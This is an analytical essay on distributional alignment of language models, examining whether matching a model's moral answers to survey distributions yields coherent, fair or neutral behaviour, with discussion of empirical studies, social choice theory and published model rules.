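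Training a model on something unrelated to morality can make it appear to hold a range of moral views. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one version of a model to favour southern American teams and another to favour coastal ones. On eight of nine political questions, the original model had put more than 95 per cent of its probability on a single answer. Both trained versions spread their answers more widely, and on some questions the centre of their answers moved by several points. But the wider spread did not reflect coherent positions. When the researchers asked the southern version to explain why it had given gay marriage a 1 on a scale up to 9, one reply defended the rating, another said it should have been a 9, and a third called marriage equality a basic human right.

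### From ratings to judgements of particular cases

The closest test of whether a model's moral ratings carry over to particular acts is to give it a moral questionnaire and then ask it to judge such acts. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now several generations old, in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024). In each conversation, the model completed the MFQ-30 and rated 68 descriptions of wrongdoing from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, the set that Kirgis also used. The researchers kept 189 valid conversations for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude.

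The models' answers were about as consistent as people's within each instrument, but there was almost no connection between the instruments. The five foundation scores explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in most kinds of verdict, and about 10 per cent at best. Five meaningless scores would explain about 3 per cent by chance in samples of this size. Among people, the foundation scores explained 17 to 38 per cent. In Claude's answers, the purity score predicted every kind of verdict, including those about fairness and physical harm, while the fairness score did not even predict verdicts about fairness.

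Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, but the figures do not establish that. If a model always says that cruelty matters and always condemns it, its answers are coherent, yet the questionnaire explains no variation in its verdicts because they do not vary. The differences between one model's conversations may be mostly noise around a single outlook. The test suits a distributionally matched model much better, because such a model is supposed to express different outlooks in different conversations. Its ratings in a conversation should therefore help predict its verdicts in the same one. If they do not, the model has reproduced the spread of human ratings without the outlooks behind them.

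The connection between values and verdicts is also unstable in more recent models. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, moral dilemmas in six languages. In four of the languages, wording related to care in translated dilemmas predicted whether the models would permit an act. The researchers also used dilemmas that people had judged in their own languages, along with those people's moral values. These values had few and inconsistent links with the models' decisions, and care had no significant link in any language. A connection between ratings and verdicts in English is therefore weak evidence of the same connection in Hindi.

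### Giving the model values directly

The connection is stronger when a prompt tells the model what to value. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) uses ten prompts, one for each value in Schwartz's theory. One asks the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, meaning status and control over people and resources. Seven models then completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire and five other instruments, which covered donations to charity, helpfulness, everyday actions, personality, and a game in which players choose between private gain and giving.

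For each instrument, the researchers correlated each value with each behaviour among the simulated people and compared the resulting table with one from human studies. The average correlation between the two tables ranged from 0.46 to 0.68, depending on the model. The match was best for the charity game (0.78) and worst for helpfulness (0.39). Models can evidently predict that a person who values power would keep more of the money.

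This does not yet show that values carry over to behaviour. Most of the behaviour measured consists of answers to further questionnaires, and a model playing a charity game gives away no real money. The comparison also ignores the overall size of the correlations. If benevolence had a correlation of 0.2 with giving among real people and 0.8 among simulated people, and every other correlation were inflated in the same proportion, the two tables would still count as a perfect match, even though each simulated person's dominant value would determine nearly everything they did.

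In one condition, which bears directly on questionnaire matching, the researchers showed the model a completed Portrait Values Questionnaire instead of describing a value, and left it to infer the outlook from the answers. The average match with the human table fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the completed questionnaire (0.68 against 0.66), but Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can infer how a person would act from that person's ratings, but others, including large ones, hardly can.

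*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* changed the models' internal activity instead of the prompt. It used about 200 short scenarios to build the vector for each foundation, where the Norwegian steering experiment had used one pair of sentences, and it chose the layer separately for each of 14 models. This worked much better, and in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the relevant MFQ-2 score rose or fell almost in proportion to the strength of the steering.

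The researchers then pushed the models from authority towards care and gave them a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. According to theory, benevolence and universalism should rise, while tradition and conformity should fall. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 76 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent expected by chance. That figure overstates the method's success a little, because two of the six scores were averages that included others on the list, and even a barely measurable shift counted as a success. On a single question about political ideology, only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted, and several assistant models did not move at all.

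So the same internal direction affects two questionnaires that differ in wording and underlying theory, which would be surprising if the model had learned each set of answers separately. However, the study measured everything through ratings, and its authors acknowledge that they did not comprehensively measure side effects such as changes in refusals, bias or toxic language. Pushing a model along this direction also moved its average towards one foundation, whereas reproducing a population's spread would require a different push in each conversation.

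### How weakly values predict behaviour in people

People's moral ratings don't determine everything else they do, so a matched model's ratings shouldn't be required to either. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, compared moral questionnaire answers with self-reported behaviour in three Dutch samples of between about 1,400 and 2,400 people. Scores for care and fairness were not significantly linked to volunteering or to looking after a sick or elderly person. In the second sample, adding scores for four other moral values to age, sex and education explained at most 2.7 percentage points more of the variation in whether people followed the COVID-19 rules.

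The third sample suggests why. A general score for care and fairness hardly predicted how often people ate meat substitutes, with a standardised coefficient of 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect link. A score from questions about animal welfare predicted it better, at 0.23, and once the researchers included that score, the general one was no longer a significant predictor. Before a value can affect what people do, they have to notice that it applies, weigh it against other values, form an intention and carry it out. The researchers give the example of a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty. This person may refuse to bend the rules to get a friend a permit, but will not toss a coin to decide whether to save the friend or a stranger from drowning.

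These figures are limited because the respondents described their own behaviour and the questionnaires were shortened versions that left out purity. But earlier studies of specific moral behaviours also found correlations of no more than 0.2 to 0.3, so values explained at most 4 to 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

If a model copied a population faithfully, its ratings would therefore give some information about how it judges described cases and very little about how it acts. So a moral questionnaire cannot specify how a model should act, even if the model matches it perfectly. A developer who wants the model to handle end-of-life questions as a population would needs that population's answers about end-of-life cases. The developer may also want the model to live up to its stated values more reliably than people do. That is a sensible aim, but it is no longer matching, and the developer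 should say where the matching stops.

### One user, one answer

Suppose the ratings do carry over, and a young man asks a matched model whether he has a duty to answer a call-up for military service. In the invented population from the first section, 25 per cent rate the duty to defend one's country 1 or 2, and 55 per cent rate it 4 or 5. A model that follows these shares might tell him one day that he has a clear duty to go, and the next day, in a new conversation, that he has none. The chance of getting opposite answers in two conversations is 27.5 per cent (2 × 0.25 × 0.55). If he wants permission to refuse and keeps asking, he has a 76 per cent chance of getting it at least once in five conversations.

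A user who is told in a single reply that refusing is acceptable cannot tell whether 10 or 90 per cent of the population would agree. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that a method can use many people's preferences and still produce an output that does not represent their different opinions. A matched model does represent them, but only someone with access to thousands of its conversations, such as the developer, can see the range of opinion.

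A matched model gives each answer as often as it would if it drew one respondent at random for every question and repeated that person's answer. Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, calls this procedure a random dictatorship, because the favourite option of one randomly drawn voter becomes the decision. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) observes that language models already resemble such a lottery before fine-tuning, and that a writer's chance of being drawn depends on how much text they contributed. Matching replaces these accidental weights with ones that the developer chooses and can publish.

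The procedure is fairer than its name suggests. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) argues that the lottery gives everyone a chance of having their preferences respected, whereas an ordinary dictatorship ignores everyone but one person, and that repeating the lottery amounts to taking turns. If everyone agrees on an answer, the lottery always produces it.

The lottery also gives nobody a reason to lie. If a developer trained a model towards the average rating, which is 3.45 in the invented population, a respondent who favours a 4 could pull the average closer to 4 by answering 5. Under the lottery, answering 5 would only make the model give more 5s, which this respondent likes less than 4s. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorship with equal chances is the only rule that treats all voters alike and never rewards a false ranking,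 among rules that rely on voters' rankings of three or more options and never pick an option when everyone prefers some other one. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to AI systems in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, showing that, if people's preferences fit a simple linear model, one set of model parameters can have the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a person by lot.

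These virtues mostly belong to the respondents, though, and the young man with the call-up papers is a user. Taking turns evens things out over many conversations, but he may have only one. Resistance to lying matters only when respondents know that their answers will shape a model, which was not true of the people who supplied the published questionnaire norms. (Whether drawing by lot is morally neutral is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

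The lottery's main drawback is that it passes over compromises. Suppose a hospital's patients form four equal groups, each with its own favourite rule for allocating scarce treatment. Each group values its favourite at 1 and the other groups' favourites at 0, and all four value a fifth rule at 0.9. The lottery never picks the fifth rule, because it is nobody's favourite, so the average patient gets 0.25 instead of 0.9. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies how much welfare this can lose, using a standard model in which people usually but not always vote for what benefits them most. With m options, the best one can produce close to m times as much total welfare as the lottery does on average, so with five options the lottery could deliver as little as about a fifth of what was possible. Gibbard himself thought the method "leaves too much to chance" for real elections.

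### Four ways out

Developers can avoid giving each user an unexplained draw from the distribution, but every method gives up part of the original aim.

| Method | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Report the shares | The proportions, visible to every user | The model no longer expresses the views itself |
| Keep one sampled outlook for a whole conversation | The spread across conversations, and coherence within each | A user still sees one outlook |
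| Describe several views | The range of opinion, with reasons | The proportions, unless the reply adds them |
| Match only when answering survey questions | Accurate simulation of a population | Any influence on the values of the deployed model |

**Reporting the shares** means telling the young man that 55 per cent of the population sees a duty, 25 per cent does not and 20 per cent is in between. This suits current models, which usually state percentages more accurately than they reproduce them. The model can also look up the figures in the published target instead of learning them. But every user gets the same reply, so the model is no longer distributionally aligned by the formal definition. The young man also gets no advice on what he should do, and he may mistake the most popular view for the best-supported one.

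**Keeping one outlook** means drawing a respondent at the start of a conversation and answering every question as that person would. Yehudai and colleagues' results suggest that the developer should describe the outlook in words, because some models infer little from a completed questionnaire. This approach keeps answers coherent within a conversation, but the young man can still get opposite advice on different days. Giving each user a permanent outlook would prevent that, but a tenth of users would then have an adviser that always rejects any duty to their country, because of a random draw they were never told about. At the least, the model would have to say that it is presenting one view among several and how common that view is.

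**Describing several views** is the Overton pluralism described in the first section. It serves the young man best if he wants to think the question through, because it gives him the reasons as well as the positions. Without figures, a view held by 3 per cent of people can take up as much space as one held by 60 per cent. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and the questionnaire does not settle that.

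Restricting matching to survey questions is the safest and least ambitious choice. Researchers can still simulate a population, but the developer sets the chatbot's conduct another way, so matching is no longer an alternative to single-target alignment.

For advice, the best of these options is probably to describe the main views, give their shares where good data exist, and name the population. This keeps most of the appeal of matching, because the developer does not have to present one contested answer as correct. But an AI agent that has to act, for example by giving away a charity's budget, can't just report that donors disagree. If the decision is divisible, the agent can split the money in proportion to the donors' views instead of using a lottery. Otherwise, the developer needs a rule for making the decision, and a distribution of ratings does not supply one.

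### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer deciding whether a matched model is pluralistic in use should first look at how the developer trained it and ask for a control model whose answers are equally spread out but unrelated to the human shares. Jo's single temperature setting is a version of this control that takes little work. Any benefit that the control also shows comes from less certain answers, not from the human data.

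The reviewer should then remove the answer options, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) does. The model replies in its own words, as if in an interview, and a second model sorts the replies into the survey's categories. The second model's agreement with a human expert was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people should check a sample of its sorting. If the model's answers match the human shares on the questionnaire but its written replies nearly all take one side, the developer has matched only the questionnaire answers.

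The reviewer should next test particular cases by having the model complete the questionnaire and judge a set of described acts, in random order, in several hundred conversations. The reviewer should first confirm that the ratings and verdicts vary between conversations, then measure how much of the variation in the verdicts the ratings explain. For the MFQ-30 and the descriptions of wrongdoing, the human range of 17 to 38 per cent is a reasonable target. A figure near zero means that the ratings are unrelated to the verdicts, and one near 100 per cent means that the simulated people are caricatures. The reviewer should repeat this in every language the model serves, and ask the model to justify some of its answers, because a model that gives a 1 and then argues for a 9 has no view for the rating to represent.

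Accuracy at predicting individuals' answers is a poor substitute for these tests. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), training on World Values Survey answers raised the share of correct predictions by 8 to 15 percentage points but also narrowed the spread of the answers. The most accurate model was right 57.9 per cent of the time but kept only half of the human spread.

The reviewer also needs to see what ordinary users see. One useful measure is how often the model gives opposite advice in two separate conversations about the same question, first with identical wording and then with small changes. For another, volunteers each have one conversation with the model about a disputed question and then estimate how many people in the reference population hold each view. If their estimates are no better than those of people who never used the model, its pluralism is invisible to its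 users.

Finally, the developer should run the same checks on the model as it was before matching and report every difference, including in general knowledge, refusals, honesty and ordinary writing. Jo's unfinished jokes were easy to spot, but a reviewer would have to test deliberately to find that a model had become slightly more willing to help with something dangerous because a small share of respondents saw nothing wrong with it.

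## Whether matching avoids imposing moral conclusions

A company whose chatbot discusses conscription, divorce and abortion with millions of people has a moral influence that nobody voted to give it. The main argument for distributional alignment is that it lets the company build such a chatbot without imposing its own moral conclusions. Testing the model's behaviour cannot settle whether this is true, because even a model that perfectly matched its target population's answers might impose something on its users.

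### The case for neutrality

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even a developer who discovered the true moral theory could not convince everyone of it by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. The philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building the theory into a powerful technology would force it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on combining people's judgements, likewise describes alignment as a search for fair ways to include the values people actually hold.

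Distributional alignment looks like a good candidate for such a fair method because the developer does not pick the answers. Two engineers may disagree about whether people have a duty to defend their country, but if both use the same survey, they will train the model towards the same five percentages.

Matching also counts each person equally. In a population of a million, every member adds one millionth to the share of the answer they chose. A minority view keeps its share, whereas majority rule would give it none.

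Finally, outsiders can check the match if the developer publishes the survey. They can recalculate the share of respondents who gave each answer, put the same questions to the model and count its answers. They have no comparable way to check whether a model's moral answers are wise.

Gabriel considers principles that people with different beliefs already share, principles they would choose without knowing their own place in society, and principles they could adopt through votes and discussion. Gabriel does not propose matching, and its supporters have to show that it is fair in a similar sense.

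### Choosing the people instead of the answers

Some researchers hope to avoid writing moral principles for AI by having it learn values from examples of human behaviour. Gabriel replies that someone still has to make a moral decision about whose behaviour to use and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. Matching requires similar moral decisions about which questionnaire, population and weights to use. In the earlier example of three countries, changing only the weights moved agreement with an item from 63 to 34 per cent. A developer who wanted a particular conclusion could calculate the results for several populations and choose the population that best supported it.

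Defenders of matching can answer that it leaves the developer far fewer choices. Setting the answers to the MFQ-2 by hand takes 36 moral decisions, while matching takes a handful that apply to every item. This also makes it harder for the developer to get a preferred result, because one who picks Egypt for its high loyalty ratings has to accept its high purity ratings as well.

The developer could also commit to a population and a set of weights before looking at any answers. This resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people cannot favour themselves because they choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or social position. But a real developer already knows roughly how Swedes and Nigerians differ about homosexuality, so committing early prevents little more than fine adjustments.

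This reply partly succeeds. The choices are fewer and easier to see, but each one has a wider reach, since a single decision about weights can shift the model's answers to every question. Publishing the choices also lets people object, but it doesn't give them any power to change those choices. For example, a reader in Lagos who learns that Nigerians make up 2 per cent of the target can complain, but the developer is free to ignore the complaint.

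### Popular views and correct ones

A view can be widely held and still be wrong. Gabriel applies this distinction between facts and values to AI, arguing that a system cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, since those people could be mistaken. Most people in the past accepted practices that now seem seriously unjust. A model matched to the answers of free adults in a slave-owning society would probably have defended slavery in most conversations. Repeating the survey every few years would let the model follow changes in public opinion, but only after they had happened.

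Moral uncertainty is a weaker reason for matching than it looks. The argument is that matching is modest, because a developer who does not know which answer is right should not back any of them. But suppose the developer thinks answer A has a 70 per cent chance of being right and answer B a 30 per cent chance. A model that always gives A has a 70 per cent chance of being right, while one that gives A and B in those proportions has a 58 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An unsure developer therefore has a reason to have the model give the likelier answer, or explain both and say how uncertain they are, but not to have it alternate between them.

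The share of people who choose an answer is not the probability that it is right. Survey answers could be evidence about the right answer if people were fairly reliable judges, but that would not support matching their distribution. Suppose 1,001 people choose independently between two answers, and each has a 55 per cent chance of choosing correctly. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority is then right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so the model should always give the majority's answer. If people are no better than chance, their answers are not evidence at all and give no reason to match the distribution.

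The better defense of matching is that it aims at legitimacy rather than truth. Winning an election doesn't prove a party's policies right, but most people accept that the winner may govern. Similarly, people who live with an influential technology may be entitled to a say in how it behaves, even if their views are wrong.

This answers the objection but raises the question of what the respondents agreed to. Gabriel says that voting and public discussion can make decisions about AI legitimate because people have actively endorsed the result. The people who completed the MFQ-2 for a survey firm were describing themselves and did not vote on what a chatbot should tell others. Someone can rate chastity a 5 and still object to a chatbot promoting it to other people's children. A developer who wants to claim legitimacy would have to ask the population whether it wants models to match its answers,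 and accept a refusal.

### Cruel answers

Suppose a survey asks what should happen to a man who stole food from a shop, and 46 per cent of respondents choose compensation, 32 per cent prison, 14 per cent unpaid work and 8 per cent a public flogging. If a million users ask a model matched to these answers the same question, it recommends flogging to about 80,000 of them.

The developer will probably want to remove that answer. The usual way is to set its share to zero and divide the other shares by 0.92, so that they add up to 100 per cent again. The table compares this with moving the whole 8 per cent to prison.

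| Answer | Survey | Flogging removed, rest rescaled | Flogging's share moved to prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 46% | 50.0% | 46% |
| Prison | 32% | 34.8% | 40% |
| Unpaid work | 14% | 15.2% | 14% |
| Flogging | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Rescaling assumes that people who favour flogging would otherwise have divided like everyone else. It is at least as plausible that most of them would have chosen prison, the harshest answer left. The developer has therefore made two moral decisions, judging flogging unacceptable and assigning half of the 8 per cent to compensation, which supporters of flogging may think far too soft.

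Removing an answer can also change how much each group counts. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 44 per cent favour flogging, compared with 4 per cent of everyone else, which gives the same total of 8 per cent. Removing that answer reduces the group's share of the remaining answers from 10 per cent to 6.1 per cent. The developer could rescale the answers within each group to restore the balance, but it would first have to decide which groups to protect.

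Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could define a window of reasonable answers by a minimum level of support, possibly with extra restrictions for safety. Popularity is a poor guide to whether an answer is cruel, although a cut-off based on it seems to avoid judging any particular answer. A cut-off at 10 per cent would remove the flogging answer from this survey. In a country where 5 per cent of people think it wrong to kill animals for food, it would also remove that view, and it would keep a cruel view that 30 per cent hold.

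Defenders of matching do better if they concede that the model needs a moral minimum and base it on principles that people with very different outlooks accept. Gabriel suggests human rights, noting that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. Ratto and colleagues also say that pluralistic systems need explicit limits, based on safety and rights, on which perspectives they present or act on. The developer would then impose a few widely shared moral conclusions and match the population's answers on everything else.

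Setting a moral minimum is sensible, but the developer can then claim only to impose no moral conclusions beyond that minimum. People also agree less about the minimum when it is applied to a real case. Courts in several countries still order caning or flogging, so a rule against cruelty excludes these punishments only if the developer sides with those who call them cruel. Gabriel accepts this consequence, arguing that developers may have to rule out oppressive practices even where a society widely supports them.

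### Opinions formed under pressure or on false information

People form their moral opinions in circumstances they did not choose, which are often unfair. A woman who depends on her husband's family may say, and even believe, that wives should obey. Ratto and colleagues warn that distributional pluralism can offer a "seemingly neutral account of plurality" while hiding the social processes behind it. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that few organisations have the computing power, data and institutional authority that large-scale alignment requires, so dominant actors have an outsized influence on the preferences that developers train models to satisfy.

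A popular chatbot could also influence how people answer moral questionnaires. If millions of people consult a matched model, the next survey will partly measure opinions that the model helped to form, and a developer who matches the model to that survey will be matching it partly to its own influence.

A model matched to survey answers also reproduces moral judgments that rest on false beliefs. Suppose that 30 per cent of a population think it wrong to vaccinate children, and that half of that group think so only because they have heard that the vaccine causes infertility. If everyone knew the facts, the share would be 15 per cent. A model matched to the raw survey would therefore call vaccination wrong twice as often as an informed population would.

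The natural remedy is to ask people again after they have had information and time to think, as in a deliberative poll. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that developers use existing research on selecting citizens' assemblies that represent a whole population. Such an assembly might well lower the share in the vaccine example towards 15 per cent.

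But a reflective sample also imposes a standard, because someone decides which facts to present, which experts to invite and what counts as good deliberation. These choices are fairly easy for vaccines and much harder for abortion, where a briefing that begins with the development of the fetus may lead to different answers from one that begins with the health of the woman. Conitzer and colleagues raise a similar worry about correcting people's feedback for psychological biases. They ask whether the "true" values that such corrections aim at exist, and whether someone could use the corrections to remove inconvenient opinions.

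The most ambitious version of this remedy is coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It aims at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. No survey could confirm that a developer had got this right. One of the main attractions of matching was that outsiders could check it, and this becomes harder the further a target moves from the answers people gave. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing the share of people who gave each answer before and after deliberation, along with all the briefing material, so that critics can see what the deliberation changed.

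Ratto and colleagues also mention corrective weighting, which would give more weight to people neglected in the raw distribution. This addresses the problem of power directly, but it no longer counts each person equally, and the developer must decide who has been treated unjustly.

### Moral truth as a percentage

Matching counts a model's answers to a moral question as right if the model gives each answer as often as people do. Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can reasonably object. A realist who is sure that flogging a thief is wrong would see a model that recommends it in 8 per cent of conversations as faulty, like a calculator that gets 8 per cent of its sums wrong. Many religious believers would say that a model should not treat God's commands as one opinion among others, to be repeated only as often as people accept them. Gabriel observes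 that much of humanity would turn first to religion for the values that should guide AI.

Rights raise a similar difficulty. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that rights work as trumps, which override claims about the general good. If 60 per cent of a population think that a religious minority should be free to worship, a matched model defends that freedom in only 60 per cent of conversations, so it doesn't treat the freedom as a right.

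The best reply comes from Rawls, who wanted public principles of justice to be independent of disputed religious and philosophical doctrines. A devout Muslim, a Catholic and an atheist can all support freedom of worship for different reasons, and each can still believe the others are mistaken. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. A developer can likewise adopt matching as a fair way to live with disagreement without denying that there are moral truths. Gabriel adds that the dispute over moral realism matters less here than it seems, because developers can align AI only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. A realist developer would still have to decide whose beliefs to use.

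Rawls's reply works better for laws than for chatbots. A law can protect freedom of worship without declaring believers' faith false. A matched chatbot gives as its own answer that people have a duty to obey God, and in the next conversation that they have none. Believers and atheists could both accept the law and still find the chatbot offensive. Both could accept a chatbot that instead reported what share of people hold each view, but its answers would no longer match the human distribution.

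A developer also has to decide which questions a model should answer by matching the human distribution. If 10 per cent of a population believe that vaccines contain tracking devices, hardly anyone would want a model to say so in a tenth of its conversations. The line between open and settled questions is harder to draw in ethics. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, which tested how language models handle political questions, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) decided that a model should present several viewpoints on 150 matters of political opinion but give direct answers on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered the questions about rights directly 64.6 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to 68.8 per cent of them with several viewpoints. These models are now old, but the difference shows that even questions about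 universal rights cannot be clearly classed as open or settled.

### Neutral procedure, justification and effect

People who call matching neutral could mean that its procedure, the reasons for using it, or its effects favour nobody. The procedure is largely neutral and the reasons can be fairly neutral, but the effects cannot be neutral.

Social choice theory has two exact tests for a neutral procedure. The first is anonymity, which Conitzer and colleagues explain as the requirement that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. The second requires that if everyone who chose 1 had chosen 5, and the reverse, the results for 1 and 5 would also swap. Matching the answers of a complete population passes both tests. With a weighted sample, swapping the answers of a graduate and a non-graduate can change the target, but the weights are meant to give everyone in the wider population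 an equal say.

Several of the repairs above fail these tests. A ban on endorsing flogging treats that answer differently from the rest no matter how many people choose it, and giving a disadvantaged group extra weight violates anonymity. The tests also apply only once the population and the items have been chosen, so they cannot show that the developer chose these fairly.

Fisher and colleagues, drawing on political philosophy, define a justification as neutral if it does not depend on one idea of the good life being better than others. They think this kind of neutrality may be achievable for those who accept that it rests on particular values, such as tolerance. Matching can meet this definition because the argument that people disagree and that each should count equally does not assume that a secular life is better than a pious one. The argument still assumes equality, which people who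 think that elders or religious scholars should have more say in moral matters will not accept.

The developer's actual reasons matter too. If it chooses Sweden as the reference population because it finds Swedish views enlightened, the justification is not neutral, however closely the model matches the Swedes. As Fisher and colleagues note, nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions. Outsiders can only judge the developer's published reasons and ask whether people who dislike the resulting answers could accept those reasons.

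A method has a neutral effect if it leaves every moral view as strong as it would otherwise have been. Matching can fail this test because the developer's choice of population helps one side of a disagreement. Suppose 80 per cent of people in a town hold a view that only 20 per cent of the country shares. A model matched to the country would express the town's majority view in only a fifth of conversations, so townspeople who take its advice seriously would be drawn towards national opinion. A model matched to the town would protect the local majority but put more pressure on local dissenters.

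Matching may also challenge some kinds of belief more than others. A person who thinks moral questions have no final answers will not be troubled by a chatbot that gives different answers on different days, but the variation itself challenges someone whose morality depends on the authority of a text or tradition.

No other method has a neutral effect either. Fisher and colleagues argue that silence helps whichever side is already stronger, and that a moderate position between left and right is still a position. They add that an action's consequences are too uncertain for anyone to confirm that it affected all sides equally.

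### The rivals on the same terms

| Target | Neutral procedure? | Neutral justification? | Neutral effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a population | Yes, once the population and items are fixed and if no answers are removed | Possible, if it rests on equal respect | No |
| One stated set of values | No, its writers choose | Possible for widely shared principles, not for a single doctrine | No |
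| Voting or deliberation | Mostly, but the voting rule or the briefing can decide the result | Possible, if it rests on equal respect | No |
| Several views in each reply | Partly, since someone decides which views are reasonable | Possible, if it rests on the user's freedom to decide | No, though each reply is less one-sided |

A developer could instead write down one set of values, without claiming that the procedure is neutral. It can then ban cruelty openly, give its reasons, and treat every user the same. The weakness of this approach is that agreement on general words can hide disagreement about what they mean. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness, privacy and transparency. The documents differed substantially in how they interpreted and applied these principles. Companies had written more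 of them than any other kind of organisation, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were under-represented. A survey has an advantage here because people respond to specific statements, although they may still interpret those statements differently.

**Voting and deliberation.** These methods can provide the active endorsement that survey answers lack, but equal votes do not settle which result is fair. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options:

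| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable voting rules that treat all 23 voters equally choose three different winners. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method drops the narrowest majority, the one for A over B, and B wins.

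If the first choices were survey answers, a matched model would answer A in 35 per cent of conversations, B in 39 per cent and C in 26 per cent. Matching would avoid the need to pick a winner, but it would leave out the fact that 13 of the 23 voters rank C second.

Matching also handles near-duplicate options better than simple plurality voting. In another of the paper's examples, 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent an Indian one. If the two floors of the Chinese restaurant are listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent against 26 and 26. Matching would still give the two floors a combined 52 per cent. This is useful for a chatbot, which can express the same moral view in many slightly different wordings.

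A population could also vote on whether to use matching. A matched model adopted by such a vote would have a much stronger claim to legitimacy than one a developer had matched to existing survey data. Some voting rules produce probabilities instead of a single winner, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair. They also suggest that others may need to speak for small children and animals, since neither surveys nor votes include them.

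**Approximate neutrality.** Fisher and colleagues give up on full neutrality and describe eight techniques for approximating it, following the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. In a single reply, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all the reasonable viewpoints, or label its bias. Across all its replies, a system can treat every user alike or reflect each user's leaning, and its developer can publish its biases. The last technique is to have multiple AI systems with different leanings.

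Each technique has a drawback. A refusal can keep members of a minority from learning about their rights, and a reply that presents every viewpoint can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one. Avoiding a question can also suggest an answer. For example, if a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model states the current share, the user may think the model approves of that share.

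Matching is not one of the eight, although Sorensen co-wrote both this paper and the one that defined distributional pluralism. One of the paper's technical arguments is that a language model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply. This counts against matching, because a matched model's individual replies are usually biased.

Models can already make each reply more balanced by presenting several viewpoints. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o did this for 99.3 per cent of the political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on 20.8 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o classified the replies, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found 75 per cent agreement.

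### What OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen

The companies behind two of the most widely used families of models have published rules for them. OpenAI revised its rules, called the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document and sets limits within which developers, and then users, direct the model. The revision dropped most of the detailed style guidance but kept a firmer rule that the model should treat questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the person wants to hear.

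OpenAI's default is much closer to Overton pluralism than to matching, as an example from the new Model Spec shows. In the example, reproduced in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by the AI commentator thezvi, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of federal agencies. The approved reply explains how supporters and critics see the decision, while the rejected reply describes it as a conservative attack on the agencies. A model matched to all Americans would give a supporter's view in some conversations and a critic's in others. A model matched separately to each party's voters would deliberately slant its answer for this user.

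The Model Spec also bears on matching what people would think after reflection, because it warns against a model privately deciding what a person "really" wants or what a future society should choose. The model may point out overlooked consequences and help people reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. By that standard, a developer could train a model on the answers of people who had deliberated, but not on the model's guesses about what people would say after deliberating.

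OpenAI does settle some moral questions itself. Reason's *OpenAI* (2025), a law blog post, called an earlier version of the Model Spec "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral". Its examples included the bans on praising violent extremism and on hateful content about protected groups. According to thezvi, the October revision left the red lines unchanged. These rules serve the same purpose as the ban on flogging in the example above, and OpenAI imposes them without asking how many people disagree.

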